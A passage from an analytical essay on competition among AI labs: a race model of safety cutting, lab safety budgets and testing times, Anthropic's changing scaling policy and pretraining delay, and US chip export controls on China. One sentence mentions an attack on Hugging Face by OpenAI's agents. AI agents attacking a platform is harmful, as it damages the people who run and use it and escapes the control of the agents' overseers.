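With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower would then get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from staying behind, so it has no reason to cut safety further. Doubling the gap instead would also raise the leader's safety to 0.4.

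Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when chance decides each team's capability. If capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the same range as safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
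| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table. More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how close their rivals are. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a reason to cut precautions that it wouldn't have if it could only guess.

That complicates the case for labs publishing more about their progress. If Anthropic learns from OpenAI's figures that the two are level, both may hurry. But outside evaluators can also reveal how careful each lab is being, which could support an agreement to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy hinders such agreements. Labs can't stay ignorant of each other's abilities anyway, since they can try one another's released models.

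The race model's weakest assumption is that safety always slows development. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate, and cites companies that say good governance made their development smoother. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental rules, so it may not carry over to AI. Still, a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with bioweapons probably delays a lab very little. Keeping a model safe from a determined foreign intelligence agency could delay it a great deal, and the race model fits that kind of precaution much better.

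### What a short timeline would change

The model has no dates in it, so a short timeline matters only if it changes one of the other terms.

Enmity is the factor most likely to rise when timelines are short. If AGI is 30 years away, a lab that falls behind a competitor this year loses some sales. If AGI is two years away and brings a lasting advantage, that lab might never catch up. However, enmity measures how bad a rival's success would be *compared with a disaster*. Someone who used to picture an AI disaster as an embarrassing product failure, and now pictures human extinction, should find a rival's success easier to accept. So the same forecast could raise enmity in one lab and lower it in another.

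The gap could also change in either direction. If the race ends in a year, a follower that is six months behind has little chance to catch up, which protects the leader and lets it take more care. But the follower also has no time to build data centres or train new researchers, so skipping tests is one of the few ways left to get ahead quickly. In the model, capability then counts for less and risk-taking for more, which makes every team less safe.

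Short timelines should also reduce the number of serious competitors, which usually reduces the danger, since a company founded today could hardly reach the frontier by 2027.

Labs can race without enmity if each believes it is the careful one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined a lab that expects things to go well 80% of the time if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, but only 60% of the time if a competitor does. To that lab, stopping alone seems to lower the chance of a good outcome. If every lab makes the same estimate about itself, none stops, and at least some must be wrong. This comparison also leaves out the possibility that the odds would be better than 80% if every lab went slowly.

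The model therefore predicts that a small gap between labs will make them careless. It doesn't cover how a near AGI date affects that gap, so it doesn't predict that a near date will make labs careless.

### Safety budgets and testing times

OpenAI made the clearest promise of resources for safety work. In July 2023 it said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and set up a team to work out within four years how to control it. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that much, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had broken up the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products.

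OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power the company had already secured by 2023. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even the amount it had promised.

This case is evidence about rivalry more than about timelines. OpenAI said it made the promise because it expected superintelligence soon, and nothing suggests that it had stopped expecting this a year later. By then, however, ChatGPT had become enormously popular, and the company needed chips to serve customers and train the next product. OpenAI seems to have believed that short timelines made safety research urgent, but not that this research should come before sales.

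Testing times show a similar pressure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed the need to keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, since software can run thousands of checks overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

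Comparing companies is harder. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published an edition of its AI Safety Index that graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got Ds. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The companies nearest the frontier got better grades than those chasing them, which would fit with followers being more tempted to cut corners. But Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they were worried about safety, which could explain its grade without the race model.

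Grades and testing times also don't distinguish between a lab becoming less careful and a lab staying just as careful while its models become more dangerous. If a lab devotes 10% of its research effort to safety every year and its models learn to break into computer networks, that 10% may no longer be enough. Regular figures for the staff and computing power each lab devotes to safety would at least show whether its effort was falling.

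### Promises that depend on competitors

Labs also say in advance what they will do when their models reach dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

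Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A company is unlikely to say much more directly that rivalry weakened one of its safety promises.

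The fuller explanation is more complicated. When it published the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. The thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, either.
2. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety rules.
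3. A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. A report from RAND, a research institute, judged that stopping top-priority attacks by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", and would probably take help from national security agencies.

The trouble with thresholds would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, but it gets worse when progress is fast. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biology. By the time studies like that finish, stronger models are available. A short timeline can therefore make a lab's safety decisions worse without anybody choosing to take more risk, because the evidence arrives too late.

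Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what the company will do in several competitive situations. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if, roughly, it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
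| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor takes few precautions | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

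The first and last rows together look a lot like the 2013 model, because Anthropic promises caution when the gap is large but not when it is small. It makes no firm promise in the most dangerous situation, a close race against a careless rival.

Anthropic defends this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is partly right, and in the model a follower that overtakes the leader is always less safe than the leader. But every lab can make the same argument, including careless ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would have to say so publicly.

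A promise to pause is easy to keep while the threshold that would trigger it is far away. As the threshold gets closer, the promise becomes harder to keep, and the company has more reason to rewrite it. Anthropic changed its policy before its old promise had been really tested. It said that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead, had not yet arisen.

It has also revised the threshold for automated research twice since then, in April and July. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was no faster than before because other sources of progress had slowed. That is a sensible reading of a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it is uncomfortable that the company was redefining a threshold it would soon say, in its share prospectus, it "may imminently meet".

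Some changes strengthened the policy. In April Anthropic gave the independent trust that helps govern it the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In July it required itself to disclose when it had redacted a public report, though it also narrowed the group of employees guaranteed to see the full version.

Rivalry has sometimes raised standards too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks. Anthropic also protected its models against misuse for chemical and biological weapons from May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Competitors evidently copy each other's precautions when these are inexpensive, but the promise that was abandoned could have made a company lose its place in the race.

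### Anthropic slows down

Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic partly paused. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and its protection against theft. It said that no incident had prompted this. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the fullest account of what else the company did:

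- It began moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that improve its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months.
- It held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- It limited the use of one frontier model inside the company until it had done more tests.
- It began its 14-day trial of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law.

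All of this happened during a close race, so a close race does not always make labs cut safety. Anthropic's nearest American rivals were at most a few months behind or ahead. If one was three months behind, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead.

The training delay probably set Anthropic back less than it might seem. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic also wasn't short of money. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. OpenAI had halted training of its top models for a time in September, so holding back was less risky for Anthropic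 than it would have been a few months earlier.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. Someone replied that employees would know the difference and that a fake pause would probably be exposed. Evaluators with access to the company's plans could determine more reliably whether a pause was real.

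Moving staff is harder to dismiss, because more than 100 people know whether they have changed jobs, and each engineer who leaves pretraining is one fewer working to make the next model stronger. Outsiders can't tell how large a share of the company this is. Losing 100 people would transform those teams if they had 300 people in total, but would hardly slow them if they had 3,000.

Anthropic could also reverse all of these measures. Amodei describes them as steps the company hopes to formalise over time. On 2 December, two days after the essay, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its scaling policy as current. Mowshowitz judges Anthropic's wider record as mixed, because the company sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

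Amodei recommends a wait of at least 60 days if the law binds every frontier lab, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days on its own. He made both choices in the same essay, with the same beliefs about how near AGI is, so the obvious difference is whether competitors have to wait too. If that explains the whole gap, rivalry shortens the wait by at least 46 days, or about three quarters. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic calls the 14 days a first small step and might have begun with a short trial even without competitors.

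Häggström objects to the condition itself, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. This puts Häggström among the supporters of SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which the writer Scott Alexander argued against in November. The two sides disagree about how other labs would respond if one stopped. If the others took it as a warning and slowed down, stopping could save far more time than the lab gave up. If they hired its researchers and carried on, the world would lose a relatively careful developer without any benefit.

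### The people who left

Some insiders think their employers have been too careless. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

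Robinson's complaint deserves particular attention because the person in charge of a company's safety reports knows which tests it ran and which it left out. OpenAI's training halt in September lends some support to its reply. Both could be right, since a company may hold back after a frightening incident and still have a culture that makes such incidents more likely.

Resignations are poor evidence of a trend, though. People who are satisfied with their employer's precautions don't usually announce it, and a large company will always have some unhappy staff. Coxon's warning also covered both companies together, so it doesn't show whether either company had become less careful or whether the same level of care was no longer enough for stronger models.

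Staff departures are evidence of how careful the labs are, but they might also make the labs less careful. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. If many did, the companies would lose the people most likely to insist on more testing. The departures could still do good if they persuaded governments to act.

### Near AGI, competitors or China?

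Labs that expect AGI soon also have commercial rivals and worry about China, so any of these could explain a shortened test.

The 2025 safety grades suggest that believing AGI is near is not enough to make a lab careless. Anthropic, which predicts some of the earliest dates for AGI in the industry, shared the top grade. Meta got a D, although Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, doubted that human-level AI was near. This is a loose comparison, because by 2025 Meta's chief executive was promising superintelligence. People who worry about AI also tend both to expect it soon and to care about safety, so comparing companies is weak evidence of what one company would do if it changed its mind about when AGI will arrive.

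Following a single company over time is better. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. It began slowing down that autumn, after Amodei had concluded that AI was advancing drastically faster. In this case, the company became more cautious when AGI seemed closer. But much else happened between February and autumn, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the public alarm that followed the resignations, and an election that made regulation more likely. Any of these could have caused the slowdown.

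Commercial rivalry has the most direct evidence. Anthropic named competition as a reason for weakening its policy, the people who described OpenAI's shortened tests blamed it too, and Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Companies in many industries unrelated to AGI have also cut corners to beat competitors. A lab that expected AGI in 2045 would still want to release its new model before a rival's.

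Fear of China shows up more in what companies ask of governments than in how they test their models. Abiri calls the bargain they offer the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to keep its lead. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill AI "just as it's taking off". That argument doesn't depend on AGI being near, and applies equally to an industry decades away from it. The fear may still affect safety indirectly, because without rules each lab has to decide alone how careful to be.

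The size of the American lead over China could also matter. The commenter who gave the 80% and 60% odds suspected that American labs felt freer to slow down because they had made it harder for Chinese companies to copy their models. If so, a bigger lead made labs more careful, as Armstrong and colleagues predicted. But Anthropic's American competitors had not fallen behind, so either the company cares more about the gap with China than the gap with OpenAI, or it slowed down for some other reason.

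Some future events would help to separate these explanations:

| What to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A lab shortens its tests just after an American rival's launch, although its forecasts haven't changed | Commercial rivalry |
| A lab hurries a new model into its own research while releasing products no faster than before | Belief in near AGI |
| Labs cut safety after a Chinese breakthrough but not after an equally large American one | Fear of China |
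| A law binds every American lab, and they accept long delays although China is no further behind | Commercial rivalry had been the main obstacle |
| A lab's expected date moves closer, its rivals stay where they were, and it takes more care | Belief in near AGI encourages caution |

Comparing how a lab handles releases and internal use may be the best way to distinguish commercial pressure from pressure to reach AGI first. A lab worried about sales has most reason to rush releases, because those are all that customers see. A lab worried about losing the race to AGI would care more about how soon its own researchers could use the new model. It might hold back the product, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while hurrying the model into its research. Most of what outsiders know about testing times concerns releases, so commercial pressure is easier to detect than the pressure a short timeline would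 produce.

Anthropic's delay will provide a small test in January 2027. Amodei has said he will extend it if the company's safety and security work isn't far enough along. OpenAI or Google might release a much stronger AI model before then. If Anthropic extends the delay anyway, a close rival has less influence over it than the 2013 model implies. If it starts training on schedule, it may have finished the safety work or given in to competitive pressure, and only people with access to its internal tests could tell which.

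## Do chip export controls pay off before AGI arrives?

Amodei's plan for slowing down at home relies on export controls to keep China behind. But a ban on chip sales leaves Chinese labs with the chips they already have, so it takes a while to affect their models. It also won't work forever, because China is building its own chip industry. Whether a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks therefore depends a good deal on when AGI arrives.

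People on both sides of the export control debate accept that the value of controls depends on when AGI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats the date as the fundamental question. Controls could stop China from using transformative AI at scale if it is two or three years away, but China will probably make its own chips first if it is ten or more years away. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman drew a similar distinction in January 2026, favouring tight controls on every part of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is within reach.

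### When a control starts and stops working

A Chinese lab that orders advanced chips might need 6 to 12 months to receive and install them, then another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A US ban on the sale would therefore start to weaken the lab's models after roughly two years, within a range of one to two and a half.

Bans on chipmaking machines take longer to work, roughly five years, because factories have to run short of machines before labs run short of chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on leading chips. China has been unable to buy them since 2019, but the effect on SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, became obvious only in about 2023.

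Suppose a ban passed today has no effect until year 2, then works fully until year 10, when Chinese chips become good enough to replace the missing ones. Suppose also that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. For someone whose median is *m* years away, the chance that AGI arrives while the ban is working is

2^(−2/*m*) − 2^(−10/*m*)

With a median timeline of three years, the chance that AGI takes more than two years is 0.63, and the chance that it takes more than ten is 0.10. The chance that it takes between two and ten years is therefore 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53.

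| Median for AGI | Arrives before the ban works | Arrives while it works | Arrives after it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3 years | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| 15 years | 9% | 28% | 63% |

New bans therefore look best to people with short timelines, but not extremely short ones.

A new ban on chip exports would mostly be wasted effort if AGI arrives next year, but it may do harm if AGI arrives in 2045, because it may push China to build a stronger chip industry. Someone with a 15-year median timeline gives AGI a 63% chance of arriving too late for the ban to help and a 28% chance of arriving when it does help. They should support the ban only if its benefit when well timed is more than about 2.2 times the harm it does when AGI comes late. With a three-year median, the benefit needs to be only about a fifth of the harm.

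The results depend heavily on when the ban starts to work. If it takes five years, as a machine ban might, the middle column falls to 3%, 22% and 16%. A machine ban may also last longer, because the machines are hard to copy. If it works from year 5 to year 15, the chances are 28% for a three-year median and 29% for a fifteen-year one. People who expect AGI later therefore have more reason to support machine bans than chip bans, though they also have more reason to worry about the long-run downsides of both.

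The lag applies to loosening controls too, since a chip sold to China today would take about two years to affect its models. The controls from 2022 to 2024 have already had time to work, so if AGI arrives in 2027, China will be short of chips because of them.

### From October 2022 to the defence bill

The US changed its policy several times in four years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. It also bars Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. |
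| 2023 and 2024 | It tightens the rules, and in December 2024 adds the fast memory that AI chips need. |
| January 2025 | It issues the "diffusion rule", which limits chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration repeals the rule in May. |
| April to July 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, then agrees to allow them. |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will license sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. |
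| May 2026 | The administration grants licences for H200 sales. |
| December 2026 | The House of Representatives includes three export control bills in its final version of the annual defence bill. |

The H200 decision caused the most heated argument. Sullivan called it "nuts". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. According to Brookings, the administration set three conditions: sales to China could be at most half of sales to American customers, the US government would take 25% of the price, and sellers had to check that the buyer wasn't the military.

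The expected surge in chip sales to China did not happen. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter, and that Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest. Beijing had limited imports to protect China's chip makers. By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

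The three bills had been in the works for months. Allegations about Nvidia's leadership and a customer that US prosecutors suspect of diverting chips to China moved them forward in November, and the customer denies wrongdoing. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) expected Congress to pass them within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their main provisions:

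- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
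- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. Companies such as ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines already there.

If the 18-month ban takes effect around New Year, it could expire in mid-2028. With a two-year lag, it would affect the models China trains from about 2029 to mid-2030. But the US doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China now, so the ban makes a difference only if the Trump administration would otherwise have approved them.

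The servicing rule could work sooner because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance. Refusing to service the machines China already has could reduce its output before it needs new ones. Negotiators had already softened this part of the bill, which originally banned servicing outright.

### How short of chips is China?

Export controls can be useful without stopping Chinese AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy in which the US restricts China's supply of computing power while expanding its own. On that view, the strategy's success depends on the size of the gap between the two countries' computing power.

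Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full report from Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. It estimates Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H100.

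A shortage of memory is the main reason Huawei can't make more AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that feed data to the processor quickly, and China is only starting to make it in quantity. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Huawei has been using up this stockpile since then, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The stockpile delayed much of the effect of the memory controls by about two years, so Huawei's output in 2027 will be a good test of them.

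The comparison between single sites is almost as lopsided. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and worked out how much computing equipment the units could cool. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the buildings contained.

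Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the three working AI buildings at Horinger hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The paper projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

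China could in principle make up for smaller sites by having more of them, but Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Buildings and electricity don't seem to be the main problem. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, against 56 in the US. That is more than 40% of the American total, a far higher ratio than China has in chips.

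China may still be able to train a frontier model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If each H100-equivalent can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and Horinger's chips run at 30% of full speed, the site does about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would take about seven weeks to do 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2 would take three and a half days at the same efficiency.

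So China could carry out a large training run if Huawei's software can keep that many chips working together. But its labs can't run nearly as many experiments as US labs to find out what to train, or as many copies of the finished model. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called the scale of computing power China's most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

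### What DeepSeek does with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience shows that running a model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its whole line of large Ascend systems was ready to run the model, the South China Morning Post reported. Huawei also said its chips had played a role in training, but Quartz (2026) noted that outsiders did not know how large that role was. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) of V4-Pro output, compared with $25 to $30 for its American rivals, and expected to cut the price as Huawei made more chips, according to Fortune (2026). In December, DeepSeek said Huawei's newest chips were handling substantial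 live traffic for a later model, V4.1 Flash, TechNode reported.

Other Chinese companies claim to have gone further. Brookings says Zhipu built GLM-5, a model that is good at coding, entirely with domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines Meituan's claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

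These cases suggest that controls make training on Chinese hardware slower and more expensive but no longer prevent it, if they ever did. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to unreliable software as well as the chips, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Software could improve faster than chip factories, though, because every lab that has to use Huawei's chips finds faults for Huawei to fix.

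### Smuggling, renting and copying

Smuggling is reportedly widespread, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets for China. Huang told senators in December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huawei also got around the rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million of processor wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company.

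Leaks like these weaken controls but don't make them useless. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A supporter of controls quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that controls still impose a large extra cost on China at the present level of smuggling of finished chips, and thinks location checks could cut smuggling to almost nothing.

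Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad in November because they feared a crackdown. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power to stop such rentals.

Restrictions on renting chips can work almost immediately, which is an advantage for anyone who expects AGI soon. After a ban, a lab keeps the chips it owns but can lose access to rented ones at once. Renting therefore gives Washington some leverage that selling does not. To use it, the government has to know who the real customer is, which is difficult when a lab rents through a company in a third country.

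Distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training on its answers, avoids some of the need for chips. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, Reuters reported in November. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

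If the official is right, comparing released models is a poor way to judge chip controls. A follower with few chips can stay close to the leader by copying its models through distillation, which would make the controls look ineffective. But a lab can only distil a model it can query. If American labs keep their best models for their own research, as they might during a fast takeoff, Chinese labs will have less to copy and will depend more on their own experiments. The chip shortage could then matter much more than it does now.

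### Do controls make China stronger in the end?

A Brookings article gives the case against chip controls for people who don't expect superintelligence soon. It argues that controls shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese chip makers. The article based this on a claim that AI progress had hit a wall, which has since proved false, but the rest of the argument still works for anyone who expects AGI in the 2040s. Partly because of such long-run costs, Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, wants to keep export controls but define them more clearly and update them as the industry changes.

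Some evidence suggests that export controls help Chinese chip makers. China's leading memory manufacturer, CXMT, is expected to raise its monthly capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It would have less reason to expand so quickly if Huawei could buy Korean memory.

However, selling chips might not do much to slow this. Beijing limited H200 imports even after Washington offered them, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Beijing seems to have decided on self-sufficiency whatever the US does. Looser controls would probably take some customers away from Huawei, but they wouldn't end the government's support for it.

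The loss of revenue has also been smaller than one might expect. While the US was blocking the H20 in 2025, Nvidia sold none in China for a whole quarter. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, but its data centre computing revenue fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Other customers bought almost enough to make up the difference. The loss would be more serious if demand elsewhere fell, or if China became a strong competitor in other countries.

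Makers of chipmaking machines did very good business in the first two years of export controls, despite having feared a "death spiral", according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The controls themselves look less successful, since ASML still made 29% of its 2023 sales to customers in China, and China could keep buying many of the machines it needed to expand.

A more worrying long-run risk is war over Taiwan. If China stops depending on Taiwanese chips while the US still needs them, a war would hurt China less and the US more. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that this could make Beijing more willing to attack. Nobody can reliably estimate that risk, but even a small increase in the chance of war would outweigh a great deal of chip revenue.

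The value of export controls depends largely on when China catches up in chip production. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to do so by 2030. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold, Huawei would make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei hopes to get around its lack of advanced chipmaking machines by stacking layers of circuits, but it doesn't plan to use the method in an AI chip until 2030.

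After that, forecasts get much less certain. One writer in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a very serious chance of overtaking the US in computing power after 2030, because by then China may have mastered extreme ultraviolet machines while the US runs short of electricity. If a chip ban stopped working in year 5 instead of year 10, the chance of AGI arriving while the ban worked would fall to 22% for a median forecast of one year, 31% for three years, and 12% for fifteen years, which is less than half of the original 28%.

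### Is it already too late?

The opposite objection is that AGI is so close that new controls would come too late to matter. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now think likely, most of the chips it will use are already in data centres or on order. New chip factories take years to build, so banning exports of chipmaking machines would have even less effect by then.

This is a good argument against relying on new machine bans, but it depends on the contest ending when AGI arrives. Chips also limit how many AI workers a country can run after that. Suppose a Chinese lab steals or copies an American AGI on the first day, and each AI worker needs one H100. The chips Nvidia made in 2026 could run 23 million workers, and Huawei's could run 880,000. The figure of one H100 per worker is invented, but changing it would not change the ratio of 26 to 1.

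The real ratio between the two countries would be smaller, because Nvidia sells to many countries and Chinese labs own or rent some of its chips. Running a model also depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and Huawei trails Nvidia by less on that measure. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2028 output to be 3.2% of Nvidia's by memory speed if it uses only Chinese memory, compared with about 1% by raw computing speed.

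A large difference would remain, and it could matter for years if takeoff is slow. If AGI arrived a year from now and superintelligence took another three years, a chip ban passed today would start to work about a third of the way through takeoff. The first table counts that case as a failure, so it understates the value of controls to people with very short timelines. If takeoff lasted only a few months, the table would be about right.

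Besides making Beijing less trusting, controls could make Washington less willing to agree to equal limits, since with a large lead it would be giving up more. The Cold War offers some support for this, as the US and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit strategic nuclear weapons only after the Soviets had nearly caught up. Supporters of controls can reply that a country with few chips can do less damage if talks fail, and that Washington could offer to lift the controls as part of a deal. That offer would work only if Beijing believed it, and Washington's frequent changes of policy make it harder to believe.

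### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia want

If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a new ban on chip sales would be only just in time. A ban on selling chipmaking machines would mostly be too late unless it also stopped the servicing of machines already sold. Quick measures fit this forecast best, such as catching smugglers, restricting rented computing power and stopping distillation. Anthropic asks for all three, although it also wants rules on chipmaking machines.

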